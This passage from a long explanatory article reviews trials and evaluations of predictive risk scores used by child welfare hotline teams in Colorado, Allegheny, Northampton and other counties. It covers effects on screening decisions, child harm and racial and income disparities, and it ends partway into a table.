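Much of the benefit came from a few badly affected children. Access prevented about two thirds of cases in the worst one percent of the harm index, or about 20 children. According to the 2025 version, a typical child in this group had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. Access to the score seems to have reduced repeated visits among a few children more than it reduced the number of children with any visit, which explains why the index that ignores the number of visits shows so little effect. These are the children an agency would most want to find. But the estimate depends on about 20 children,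 so a handful of cases in the other group would change it a good deal.

Grimon and Mills use those 20 children to estimate savings. At $62,500 in public costs for each maltreated child, the county and other public bodies would save $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to build the tool and run it for two years. They count every child who drops out of the worst one percent as not maltreated. They acknowledge that many of these children may already have been victims, but even a quarter of the estimated savings would exceed the tool's cost.

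Total hospital visits barely changed, which suggests that families were not simply avoiding hospitals. The paper also finds no difference in cancer visits, which the score should not affect, but this check is nearly worthless because so few children had cancer that the researchers put its statistical power at 0.09. A better reason to doubt that families avoided hospitals is that the teams investigated about as many families in both groups, so neither group had more reason to fear that a doctor would report them.

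The flat results for removals and repeat reports are hard to interpret. Removals may rise at first if teams find children in greater danger, then fall later if early visits prevent harm. The trial was also too small to detect modest changes in either direction.

### The same number of visits, to different families

Teams screened in about 30 percent of children with or without access to the risk score. In the control group, teams were only somewhat more likely to investigate children with high scores than those with low ones, and access to the score hardly changed that. The score therefore did not lead teams to investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores, which are the ways one would expect it to improve outcomes.

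The second finding changed between drafts. Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills reported in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* that the score seemed to be improving the choice of families. But in a later draft, teams with the score seemed to put slightly less weight on high risk than teams without it. Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that never opened the tool. The result was already weak (p = 0.098), and it disappeared when they removed these children from the sample. Removing cases in which nobody could have used the score is reasonable, but the change shows how sensitive the finer results are to who is in the sample.

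A team can make better choices about which families to investigate without investigating more high-scoring families. Suppose ten families all score 18 and the team has time to visit three of them. If the team can't see the score, it visits three families, and if it can, it visits three others where the children are in more danger. The investigation rate at a score of 18 is 30 percent in both cases, so a chart of investigation rates by score would show no effect.

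Something similar seems to have happened among children with the highest score, 20. In the 2025 version, among those the teams did not investigate, the later harm index was about 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above average when the team could see the score. This difference is also uncertain (p = 0.070).

The main test of whether teams chose better with the score compares later harm among all the children they screened out, whose families were not investigated. This harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score. The likely reason is that the teams screened out safer children. Families were assigned at random, so children in the groups with and without access to the score faced the same danger on average before any decision, and the teams screened out about the same share of each group.

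That estimate is also imprecise. In the 2025 version it was 0.074 with a standard error of 0.039, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Some of these children were investigated after a later report, so the difference may include the effects of those later investigations. When the researchers kept only children who were never investigated during the trial, the result was similar but less precise.

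Among the children investigated, investigators were 5 percentage points more likely to find an injury if the team had seen the score, a rise from 6 to 11 percent in the 2025 version. The injuries dated from before the visit, which supports the idea that the teams sent investigators to different children. These findings come from the investigators' own records rather than from hospitals. Investigators did not normally see the score, although they could have read it in the team's notes. Bruises, burns, fractures and similar injuries made up about a fifth of what they found, which leaves some doubt about how serious the rest was.

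The 2025 version includes two more tests that support the same conclusion. In the first, among children who scored 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to investigate those with less hospital harm in the previous six months and screen out those with more. With the score, that gap disappeared, even though the teams could not see medical records. For the second test, the researchers forecast each child's future harm from information that predated the decision. Access to the score increased the forecast harm of investigated children, relative to those screened out, by 0.116 standard deviations. This is the most precise of the four results (p < 0.01), though it depends on how accurate the forecast is.

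Better choices alone don't prevent harm. Moving an investigator from one family to another leaves the total danger unchanged until the investigator, or someone the investigator calls in, does something useful. If the whole improvement came from investigations, it must have come from the 30 percent of children who got one:

extra harm prevented per investigated child = 0.050 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations

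To explain the estimated reduction in harm, the extra benefit of a typical investigation would have to be large. In the 2025 version, control children who entered foster care had a harm index 0.34 standard deviations above that of other control children, and the extra benefit would have to equal about half that gap. Yet only about 3 percent of investigated children in this county enter foster care within 90 days. Investigations may do more good than their formal results suggest, because a parent changes something after the visit or a relative steps in. The teams may also have made better use of voluntary services and referrals to the police, although overall levels of these did not measurably change. Alternatively, the true effect on harm may be in the lower part of its confidence interval, though even half the estimated effect would be worth having.

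### Summarising the past to make room for the present

Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it summarised the family's history, which let teams concentrate on what the caller had reported, who was living with the child, and what had changed since the last referral, none of which the score covered. A score of 6 or 17 gives a team a rough idea of how worrying the family's record is, so the team can focus on what the new allegation means given that record.

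Hospital data in the 2025 version show why history is useful at this point. Children with above-median scores went to the emergency room more often than other children both before and after the referral, but around the time of the call, visits by the lower-scoring children rose to about the same level. On the day of the call, a family whose crisis will probably pass can therefore look much like one whose crisis has been going on for years.

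The paper includes a simple model of this. A team forms an impression of a child's risk that equals the true risk plus some random noise. A sensible team doesn't take its impression at face value, but mixes it with the average risk of all children:

estimated risk = (1 − g) × average risk + g × the team's impression

g = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

If true risk and noise have equal variance, g is one half and the variance of the team's errors is half the variance of true risk. If the score halves the variance of the noise, g rises to two thirds and the variance of the errors falls to one third of the variance of true risk. The team then relies less on what is typical and more on what it has learned about this child, and it makes fewer of the serious underestimates that lead to harm in the model.

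The model defines true risk more broadly than the risk of removal that the score predicts, so a team can become more accurate without following the score. But the model assumes that access to the score reduces noise. Anything else that made a team think more carefully would have the same effect in the model, so the model's agreement with the results is not evidence for the explanation about history.

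The researchers looked for direct evidence in the notes that the teams wrote during their discussions. They counted how often the notes contained certain words:

| Subject of the words | Examples | Control group | Change with access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family structure | "sibling", "older child", "custody" | 59.2 percent | +4.1 points (p < 0.10) |
| Time and urgency | "immediate", "history", "previous", "new", "current", "sober" | 65.1 percent | +4.3 points (p < 0.05) |

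The first change fits the design of the screen, which lists a score for every child on the referral and may remind the team to discuss all of them. The second change, an increase in words about time, is harder to interpret. The researchers interpret it as a shift of attention towards the current situation, but their word list covers the past as well as the present. A team that wrote "high score because of previous history" would raise the count without saying anything new about the call. The counts suggest that the score changed the discussions a little, but they don't show that teams moved their attention from the past to the present.

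The length of the meetings doesn't show whether the score freed up the teams' attention either. Teams took about 20 minutes to reach a decision, and about a minute less with the score, a difference that could be due to chance. If the score did free up any attention, the teams used it on the same referral. The researchers point out that family history usually took up only a short part of the discussion, which limits how much time a summary could have saved.

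Better evidence is that the benefits were concentrated in the more complex referrals, including those where the workers' notes expressed uncertainty. A summary of the history could make a real difference when the team has to weigh many old entries against a vague new report, but it has nothing to change in a simple case, such as one that the law requires the county to investigate. The 2025 version also found the largest reductions in harm among children in the top fifth of scores, who tend to have the longest histories. But those children also had the most harm to prevent, so a large reduction among them would be likely under almost any explanation.

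### Would any number have done?

A less flattering explanation is that seeing a score made the teams pay closer attention. If someone reads out a score of 14, a colleague may ask why it is so high, and the team may go back to the file. What they find there may be useful even if the score was a poor estimate. A second look would help most in hard cases and would lead to notes that mention more children and more history, so the results on complexity and wording fit this explanation about as well as they fit the first.

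The pause to look something up cannot explain the difference between the groups, because control teams also opened the tool and recorded that there was no score. Extra effort from being watched cannot explain it either, because the workers knew they were in a study whichever kind of family they were discussing. But no teams saw a number that carried no information, so the trial can't separate the effect of seeing a number from the effect of what the number means.

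For about 11 percent of the score group, the teams tried to open the score and could not find it. These children did no better than the control group, which is some reassurance that nothing else about being in the score group produced the benefit. But the group is small, and Grimon and Mills put the statistical power of the comparison at 0.13, so the test would probably have missed any benefit. The comparison also can't show what an uninformative number would do, because these teams saw no number.

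If the score helped by summarising a family's history, the model has to be accurate, and a county should be willing to pay for good data. If it helped by prompting caseworkers to think again, a supervisor who asks "What has changed since the last report?" might achieve the same gains without anyone scoring families. A county could test this ethically, without showing anyone a false score, by giving some teams the real score, some a plain one-page history, and some only the question.

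### What the trial held constant

Grimon and Mills suggest that several features of the county's arrangement helped the workers and the score complement each other. The score used only historical data, so workers always had something to add. Only the workers had the caller's account, and they heard it before they saw the score. They made the decision together. They knew what kinds of information the score did and didn't include, and some had contributed to the tool's design.

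The researchers say the agency deliberately limited the model's inputs, partly for practical reasons and partly to remind workers that their own diligence and expertise still mattered. A worker who knows that the score ignores the current allegation has a clear reason to consider it carefully. Including the allegation might improve the model's predictions, but workers would find it harder to tell what they could add. The researchers also cite a review of many experiments, which suggests that people and algorithms are more likely to do well together when the people are better at the task and know where their advantage lies.

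This is plausible, but the trial varied only whether the team could see the score. For both groups of families, the score used history alone, and the team heard the allegation first and decided together. The trial therefore can't show whether the benefits would have been different if the county had added the allegation to the model or given the score to one screener working alone.

The paper has a little evidence on group discussion because team size varied from day to day. The estimated benefit was somewhat greater in larger teams, but the difference could easily be chance. The county also did not assign team sizes at random, so larger teams may have met on different kinds of days or handled different referrals. Most teams had four to six members, so the effect on a person working alone remains unknown.

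A study from another county suggests that small teams and a score based only on history do not guarantee a large effect on decisions. The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied had both, and a technical fault there meant that morning teams could see the score and afternoon teams could not. Access made teams less likely to screen in lower-risk referrals and had little effect on higher-risk ones. The effects were modest and faded over time, even though teams opened the tool more often.

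That comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, even though the average scores were the same. The researchers could not reliably tell morning meetings from afternoon ones before the launch, so they could not check how much of this gap already existed. They also had no hospital records, so they would have missed it if teams had investigated families in greater danger in place of other high-scoring families, which is the change that seems to have mattered in Colorado.

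The score had a more obvious effect in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Baron and colleagues ran a 14-month randomised trial there with 4,752 referrals, in which supervisors saw the score with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, little change for other children, and fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards. The Northampton supervisors appear to have acted on the ranking itself, while the Colorado teams used the score to choose better among families with similar rankings. The trials differed in both who saw the score and what they were deciding, so we can't tell which difference led the Northampton supervisors to follow it more closely.

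## How optional scores, defaults and supervisor approval change decisions

The Northampton supervisors and Grimon and Mills's Colorado teams were free to disregard the score. Allegheny County's software restricts screeners more. For some referrals it fills in the decision, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor to change it. If the degree of restriction mattered most, Allegheny's tool should have changed decisions more than the others did.

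### Allegheny's two defaults

When a referral scores 18 to 20 and includes a child under 16, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number and preselects "screen in". When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, the software shows a "low-risk protocol" label and preselects "screen out". For all other referrals, the screener sees the number and no preselected answer. Intake supervisors can override either default, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that they do so regularly.

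The low-risk rule is narrower than its score range suggests. Scores of 1 to 12 cover 60 percent of the children in the reference set, but a single six-year-old in the household, or a single sibling who scores 13, excludes the whole referral.

If a supervisor lets a wrong high-risk default stand, an investigator visits the family and can discover that the visit was unnecessary. Nobody visits after a supervisor accepts a wrong low-risk default, so the agency learns of the mistake only if somebody calls again or the child is badly hurt. Agencies therefore have more reason to check a sample of the low-risk cases in which nobody overrode the default.

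The clearest figures on overrides are for the "mandatory screen-in", the high-risk default in the first version of the tool. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults early on, and about a third in the referrals that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. The override rate is a poor measure of the default's influence, because staff had screened in 58 percent of comparable referrals before the tool existed and so would have agreed with many of the defaults anyway.

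### More high-risk referrals, about the same total

After the launch, the screen-in rate for referrals that qualified for the flag rose from 58 percent to 71. The overall rate stayed near 45 percent, so staff must have been closing more of the other referrals. About a quarter of referrals qualified for the flag. If that share was the same before the launch, the screen-in rate for the rest must have fallen from roughly 40 percent to 36.

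The default can't have caused this rise, because the scoring fault hid the flag on most of these referrals, and staff screened those in about as often as the rest. The displayed scores may have contributed, since many were still fairly high, and so may the screeners' new duties.

### Two evaluations for the county

Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, according to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). It commissioned two Stanford University researchers to compare referrals from before and after the tool's launch. Their study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. All the referrals were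 "general protective" ones, where staff have discretion.

A decision to screen in counted as accurate if the county took further action after investigating, or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. A decision to screen out counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. The first definition is generous because a decision to screen in still counts as accurate if an investigator wrongly closes the case and a neighbour reports the child again a month later. That is fair to the screener, but it doesn't mean the outcome was good for the child.

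By these measures, accuracy rose for children whom staff screened in, though part of the gain faded over time. Accuracy may have fallen slightly for children they screened out, mostly those aged four to six, but the tool is probably not the cause. At about the time the county introduced the score, it also changed its rules on field screening, in which a worker visits the home before anyone decides whether to investigate. A visit had been compulsory for households with a child under seven. The county lowered that limit to under four, so visits were no longer compulsory for households whose youngest child was four to six.

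The evaluation also found that the tool and the accompanying policies halted a decline in the share of children screened in. The county's summary describes this as no increase in the rate. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different workloads. If the decline would have continued without the changes, investigators had more families to visit as a result.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners who had handled many referrals in both periods, although a shared score and a default might be expected to make screeners more alike. With so few screeners, they could have missed a modest change. A larger problem is that the scoring fault lasted throughout their second period, so the tool they were evaluating often showed the wrong number.

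The second evaluation avoids this problem by comparing the same early period with October 2019 to March 2021, when the county had repaired the fault and moved to a later version of the tool. Its comparison group is "child protective" referrals, which allege abuse and which Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate regardless of the score. If an outcome changed equally in both groups, the tool probably did not cause the change. The table draws on the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Phase 2* (September 2023) and the department's fuller report (2024).

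| Outcome | Referrals where staff used the tool | Referrals the county had to investigate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened in | Up 2 percentage points | Always investigated |
| Case opened for services after an investigation | Down 20 percent | Down 18.4 percent |
| Any new report within six months of an investigation | Down | No significant fall |
| New report that staff screened in | Up | Up by nearly the same amount |
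| Removal within six months | Down (p < 0.001) | Smaller fall, not significant (p = 0.801) |

The drop in opened cases in the second row was probably caused by some other change in the county, because cases fell almost as much in the comparison group, where no screener used a score. Without that group, the drop would look like evidence that the tool was sending investigators to families who did not need them. The evidence is also unsettled because the study of racial gaps by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which used the same county's data with different methods, found that investigators opened cases for a larger share of screened-in families after the launch.

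The results on new reports and removals are more favourable but need careful interpretation. Total reports fell where staff used the tool, while reports serious enough for another investigation rose in both groups. Removals fell in both groups, but the county's summary reports a statistically significant fall in only one. This does not show that the two falls differed, which would be necessary to credit the tool. The second period also includes the first year of the pandemic, when many schools were closed and teachers had less chance to notice and report concerns about children. The comparison group corrects for this only if the closures affected families in both groups equally.

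The best-supported finding is that staff became less likely to investigate children with low scores and substantially more likely to investigate those with high scores. Before-and-after data from the first three versions point to this shift, although other policies were changing throughout.

### What one more investigation does

Investigating more high-scoring families is an improvement only if the visits help. A default with a sharp threshold gives researchers a way to find out. Families just below the threshold are almost as risky, by the model's estimate, as those just above it, but only the second group gets the preselected "screen in". If investigations become more common at exactly that point, and children's outcomes change there too, the investigations are the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and the calculation is:

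effect of an investigation = change in the outcome at the threshold / change in the investigation rate at the threshold

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that staff investigate 50 percent of families just below the threshold and 70 percent just above it, and that 5.0 percent of children just below and 4.6 percent just above go to hospital with an injury. The 0.4-point difference comes from the 20 percent of families whose investigation depended on the default. For them, investigation reduces the share of children who go to hospital with an injury by an estimated 0.4 / 0.20, or 2 percentage points.

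Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, used this method on children near a threshold for being "defaulted" into an investigation. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care than those just below it. This held across sexes, races and ages. Parents of children just above the threshold were also more likely to go to jail. The researchers think investigations uncover crimes in the home, but that the children's health improved because of the investigation itself, not because a parent was jailed or the child was removed.

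The increase in preventive care suggests that recorded injuries did not fall merely because families under investigation avoided doctors, since parents hiding injuries would be unlikely to take their children to more check-ups. However, investigators may have told parents to make those appointments, and two months is too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

The result applies to families near the threshold, so it doesn't show that investigating families with much lower scores would help. It also leaves out families that a supervisor would have screened in or out regardless of the default. The method assumes that staff can't choose which side of the threshold a family falls on. Some Allegheny screeners reran the tool with altered data. If they did so near a threshold and kept the score they preferred, the families on the two sides would no longer be comparable.

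Still, this is some of the best evidence that a default can do good. Grimon and Mills's trial suggests that choosing better among families helps children, and the threshold study suggests that an extra visit to a high-scoring family also helps.

### A stronger response without a default

Northampton County's software appears to have changed decisions considerably without pre-selecting an option. In their trial there, Jason Baron and colleagues showed the score to supervisors who were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. The outcomes they report, foster care placements and services, come after the decision to screen a referral in. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron says the tool nudges the supervisor and workers to pay attention to a family, but "not in any prescriptive way". Even a very high score, which means the model predicts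 that removal within two years is very likely, does not require anyone to remove the child.

Yet placements did rise among the children at highest predicted risk. This does not prove that the score was right, because a removal prompted by the score would also count as a correct prediction. The increase in services for the same children is easier to welcome, but it too is an agency action and does not show that the children benefited.

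The fall in later maltreatment reports is better evidence, and the score is the likely cause because the researchers assigned access to it at random. The services may have made homes safer, or there may have been fewer reports about children in foster care because they no longer lived with their parents. Separation may well have protected some of these children, but it also does harm that a count of reports doesn't measure. Hospital records like those used in Colorado would help distinguish the two explanations, as would results for children who stayed at home.

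### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied used a purely optional score. It told the supervisors who led its screening teams to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise deliberate as before. The tool went live on 16 December 2021, more than a year after Grimon and Mills began showing scores, so they almost certainly studied a different county. The studies cover different children, but the two models use the same method, predict the same outcome and have the same AUC.

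The researchers had records on about 130,000 child-referrals from October 2020 to September 2023, but their main estimates use only 6,845. These estimates mostly compare referrals with and without the score after the launch, adjusting for the supervisor, the date, the allegation and other details. The researchers describe the method as difference-in-differences, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions, but they could not tell morning and afternoon sessions apart before the launch.

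With all these adjustments, use of the tool was associated with a drop of about nine percentage points in the screen-in rate for low-risk and medium-risk referrals. Without them, the drop was about 14 points for low-risk referrals. The rate hardly changed for very low-risk, high-risk and very high-risk referrals. Lower-risk families whom the teams screened in were more likely to get the informal assessment than the formal investigation.

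These results are weak evidence on their own because the direction of the raw differences depends on the sample. In the sample behind the main estimates, teams that used the tool screened in a share of referrals about six percentage points lower than other teams did, before any adjustment. In a larger sample of 12,243, they screened in a higher share, 46 percent against 39. Repeat reports within two years fell by 3 points in one comparison and rose from 51 to 56 percent in another. The finding about low-risk families is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test in a randomised trial.

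In the study, the screen coloured each score from green to red and gave it one of five labels, from very low to very high. The county attached no recommendation to the colours, but a team might still read red as an instruction. To test whether the colours affected decisions, Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just either side of each change in colour. They found no effect at most of the boundaries. Screening in and formal investigation both became more common from orange to red, so a red label acts as a weak default at most. Screening in unexpectedly became less common from very low to low risk, which suggests that chance may explain some of these differences.

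### A score that arrives after the discussion

Douglas County, Colorado, required teams to open the score after their first discussion but left the decision to them. Everyone had three hours of training. In the recorded meetings, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

In the first case, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one member reconsidered the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, and argued that nobody could rule out abuse. In the second case, the team had closed an allegation of sexual abuse because another referral about the child was already open. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with that decision, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to add the new concern. In both cases, the score prompted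 people to look again at evidence they already had.

Scores in the middle of the scale were of almost no use. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Teams had to decide yes or no, but nobody had given them a cut-off score. The screen showed the predicted chance of removal at each score, so a team could have chosen its own cut-off, but none did. Allegheny's labels give staff cut-offs at the top and bottom of the scale, though these may not be in the right place.

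Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran the randomised trial that included these meetings. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones, which may reflect fear of missing a child in danger. The score also cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summary of the research.

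The trial could say little about whether children were safer. Because the same child could have a score on one referral and none on the next, any later injury might follow from a mixture of the two conditions. The small change in decisions is just as much of an obstacle, since:

average effect on children = share of decisions changed × effect of each changed decision

If the score changes 3 percent of decisions, and each change lowers a child's chance of later harm by 10 percentage points, a large benefit, the average risk across all children falls by only 0.3 percentage points. If 5 percent of children come to harm without the score, a trial would need roughly 84,000 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A county trial that finds no effect on harm may therefore have missed a real effect.

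### What could explain the differences

| County | Who sees the score | What the system asks of them | Main change in decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegheny | Call screener and supervisor | Change the default if they disagree, at either end of the scale | More high-risk and fewer low-risk referrals screened in |
| Grimon and Mills's county | Screening team | Nothing | Same number of investigations, different families |
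| Western county | Screening team, mornings only | Nothing | Perhaps fewer low-risk and medium-risk referrals screened in |
| Douglas | Screening team | Look at the score after the first discussion | Slightly more high-risk referrals screened in |
| Northampton | Supervisor | Pay closer attention to high-risk cases | More placements and services for the highest-risk children |

The changes in decisions shown in the table do not closely follow how strongly each county pushed staff to use the score. Northampton has no default, yet its supervisors responded as one might have expected Allegheny's to. Douglas required staff to look at the score, but decisions there changed less than they seem to have in the county Grimon and Mills studied, where teams could leave the score unopened.

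The stage of the decision may matter more. A hotline team knows only what a caller said and what the files contain, and it mainly decides whether to send someone. Once a case is under way, a supervisor can respond to a high score in many ways, such as more visits, a service or a court petition. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) gives this idea some support. It examined tools that agencies use after screening a referral in, and found that confirmed maltreatment rose among high-risk children after agencies adopted them. In Northampton, too, the response came at the top of the scale. But the rise may have occurred because workers found more maltreatment or because knowing the score made them readier to confirm it, and the agencies adopted the tools by choice. No trial has given the same score to hotline staff in some cases and to investigation supervisors in others.

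The study by Rittenhouse and colleagues tests defaults more closely by comparing families just above and just below a risk threshold. These families differ in little else, so the study can separate the effect of crossing the threshold from the effect of a family's underlying risk. In Allegheny, however, several things change at the threshold. An alarming label replaces the number, the software preselects an answer, and a supervisor has to approve any other. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these changes. A county could test the effect of the preselected answer by randomly showing the label with and without it.

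Spare capacity is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it. A high score can lead to an additional visit only if an investigator is free or the team closes another referral to make room. The share of referrals screened in stayed at about 30 percent in Grimon and Mills's trial and rose by two percentage points in Allegheny's second evaluation, so both counties mostly investigated different families rather than more families. An agency with spare investigators might have visited more of the high-scoring families. Comparing the effect of scores on busy and quiet days could begin to test this, but busy days may also bring different kinds of calls.

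The law limits how much a score can change hotline decisions. In 2017, staff could choose whether to investigate 79 percent of Allegheny's referrals, so a default could affect most decisions. In Colorado, a long family history can't justify an investigation if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition. A score may therefore more easily lead a team to skip a discretionary visit than to make one that the law does not support. This would fit the results in the western county, where any effect was on lower-risk families, but not those in Douglas, where teams became slightly more willing to investigate at the highest scores under Colorado's rules. The only direct check on the law's role comes from Pennsylvania, where the score can't affect Allegheny's compulsory investigations. The second evaluation therefore used those investigations as a comparison.

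Habit may also affect how staff use a score. The effects faded in the western county, and Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the score and no longer needed it, or may have kept looking at it but given it less attention. The model may also have become less accurate after the pandemic. An agency has nothing to fix in the first case, but should retrain its staff in the second and rebuild the model in the third. Experience with the old way of working may matter too. Cheng and Chouldechova found that Allegheny's junior screeners followed the score a little more closely than senior ones, but the researchers did not assign staff to learn the job with or without a score, so the difference may have another cause.

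These explanations will be hard to separate by comparing counties, because few use predictive models. StateScoop reported that only California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties using them. Those counties also differ in law, staffing and procedures, so the useful comparisons are within a county.

Haim and Vaithianathan think the fading effects create a dilemma for agencies. Staff may stop responding to an optional score, but requiring a response removes some of the discretion the agency wanted to keep. They suggest that teams screen in every high-risk and very high-risk referral by default unless they write down a reason not to. This would at least record why staff disagreed. It would not necessarily keep the score influential, since Allegheny already had its high-risk default when the early gain in accuracy began to fade.

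## What workers' discretion does to racial and income disparities

A default that steers investigators towards high-scoring families also changes which racial and income groups they visit. Black children in the United States are 88 percent more likely than white children to go through an investigation and more than twice as likely to enter foster care, according to research that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. A model fitted to past removals could repeat that pattern. This worry contributed to Oregon dropping its screening algorithm and California abandoning plans for one. Findings from Allegheny County seem mixed, with some research finding that workers reduce the racial gap the score would create and other research finding that the score reduces the gap workers create.

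### Raw gaps and gaps at equal risk

A disparity in screening rates is the share of one group's referrals that staff screen in, minus the share of another group's. If staff screen in 56 percent of group A's referrals and 44 percent of group B's, the raw gap is 12 percentage points. The children in group A may be in more danger on average, so a raw gap does not show unfair treatment. The gap among children who face the same risk is more informative, and it can change even when the raw gap does not.

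In this made-up example, 60 percent of group A's referrals have high scores, compared with 40 percent of group B's.

| Who decides | Group A screened in: high / low scores | Group B screened in: high / low scores | All of A / all of B | Raw gap | Gap at equal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers alone | 60% / 50% | 50% / 40% | 56% / 44% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Workers with the score | 72% / 32% | 68% / 28% | 56% / 44% | 12 points | 4 points |
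| Score alone | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 60% / 40% | 20 points | 0 points |

Giving workers access to the score leaves the raw gap at 12 points but reduces the gap between families with the same score from 10 points to 4. If decisions followed the score alone, the raw gap would exceed 12 points, even though families with the same score would always get the same decision. Whether that would be fair depends on whether the score measures danger equally well in both groups.

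The effect of workers' discretion on disparities is hard to establish because nobody observes a child's true risk. Researchers have to rely on recorded measures, such as the score or a later removal. Suppose teachers and neighbours report Black families more readily than white ones. A Black child will then have a longer file and a higher score than a white child in the same danger, so among children with equal scores, the white children will be in more danger. Even equal screening rates at the same score would then mean that staff were too quick to investigate Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several older studies in which doctors seemed more likely to report possible abuse when the child was Black and to overlook it when the child was white.

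But the records also reflect real differences. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty causes maltreatment. They also point out that national Black-white differences in confirmed abuse resemble those in infant deaths and low birth weight, which do not depend on a caseworker's opinion. The raw gap therefore probably overstates unequal treatment by screeners, while the gap at equal recorded risk may understate it.

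### If the Allegheny score had decided alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' decisions in the two years after the launch with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between Black and white children was 9 points under the workers and 20 points under the score. After the county sent corrected data, the *Extended Analysis* repeated the comparison and found gaps of 7.1 and 17.9 points, which still supported the conclusion that workers reduced the disparity.

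Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), and also looked at neighbourhood poverty. They counted a neighbourhood as poor if at least 20 percent of its households were below the poverty line. The table shows the percentage screened in for each pair of groups, with the rerun figures for Cheng and colleagues.

| Groups compared | Workers before the tool | Workers with the score | Score alone |
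| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black / white children (Cheng and colleagues) | 50.5 / 42.7 | 50.2 / 43.1 | 67.9 / 50.0 |
| Referrals with a Black child / all others (Fogliato and colleagues) | 68 / 59 | 62 / 53 | 66 / 51 |
| Poor neighbourhoods / all others (Fogliato and colleagues) | 66 / 61 | 58 / 57 | 65 / 54 |

Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found comes from their rule, which screened in every child with a score of 15 or more. That was about 59 percent of the Black and white children, while workers screened in about 47 percent. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the number of investigations constant. They found a racial gap of 15 points for the score alone and 9 for workers. However, they ranked referrals by the displayed scores, many of which were wrong because of the software fault.

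Any decision-maker who relies less on the score, for good reasons or bad, will reduce the part of the gap that comes from differences in scores. If staff had followed the score for half the referrals and tossed a coin for the rest, the 17.9-point gap would have shrunk to about 9. So a smaller gap under workers' decisions than under the score alone does not show that workers recognised bias in the score.

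The regression by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that something like the made-up example happened. Workers did not respond to the score differently for Black and other children, but at the same corrected score, the odds that they screened in a referral were about 1.5 times as high if it involved a Black child. Workers produced a smaller raw gap than the score would have, but they treated families with the same score less equally.

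The accuracy figures don't reliably show whether workers did better than chance, because they changed when the analysis was rerun. Cheng and colleagues judged decisions by the outcomes the tool predicts. In the original analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and workers for 46.5 percent. In the rerun, the score was right for 48.4 percent and workers for 50.4 percent. The researchers no longer think the data show which was more accurate. They also doubt that the test is fair to workers, who aren't trying to predict removals or repeat calls, and compare it to judging a player's performance at "a game they are not actually playing". The racial difference in accuracy was more stable, at more than 13 percentage points for the score alone and less than 6 for workers in both analyses.

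The researchers also watched and interviewed workers, and concluded that workers narrowed the gap by assessing each referral as a whole and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term 10 years ago "has nothing to do with what’s going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have such records, ignoring the old ones would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race. According to the post, workers reduced the disparity whether or not they meant to.

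These comparisons are about a policy of letting the tool decide alone. Allegheny County leaders have said that it never does, though critics fear that a future budget cut could lead to automation. The comparisons also concern Version 1 of the tool. The county's Department of Human Services has since dropped that version's re-referral model, which tended to overrepresent Black children, so a later version deciding alone might produce a smaller gap.

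### Allegheny before and after the score

Rittenhouse and colleagues ask instead whether the gap changed when workers got the score. Their study, which a journal accepted in May 2026, covers 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They count a referral as Black if it includes at least one Black child, and as white if it includes a white child and no Black children. Their basic calculation is:

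effect on the gap = (change in the rate for Black referrals) − (change in the rate for white referrals)

This removes any change that affected both groups equally. The researchers also adjust for the season, the allegation, who reported it, the children's ages and any mention of drugs or alcohol. To compare referrals across years, they use Version 3 scores, which the county later calculated for all referrals since 2013.

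| Outcome | Black–white gap before | Change after the launch |
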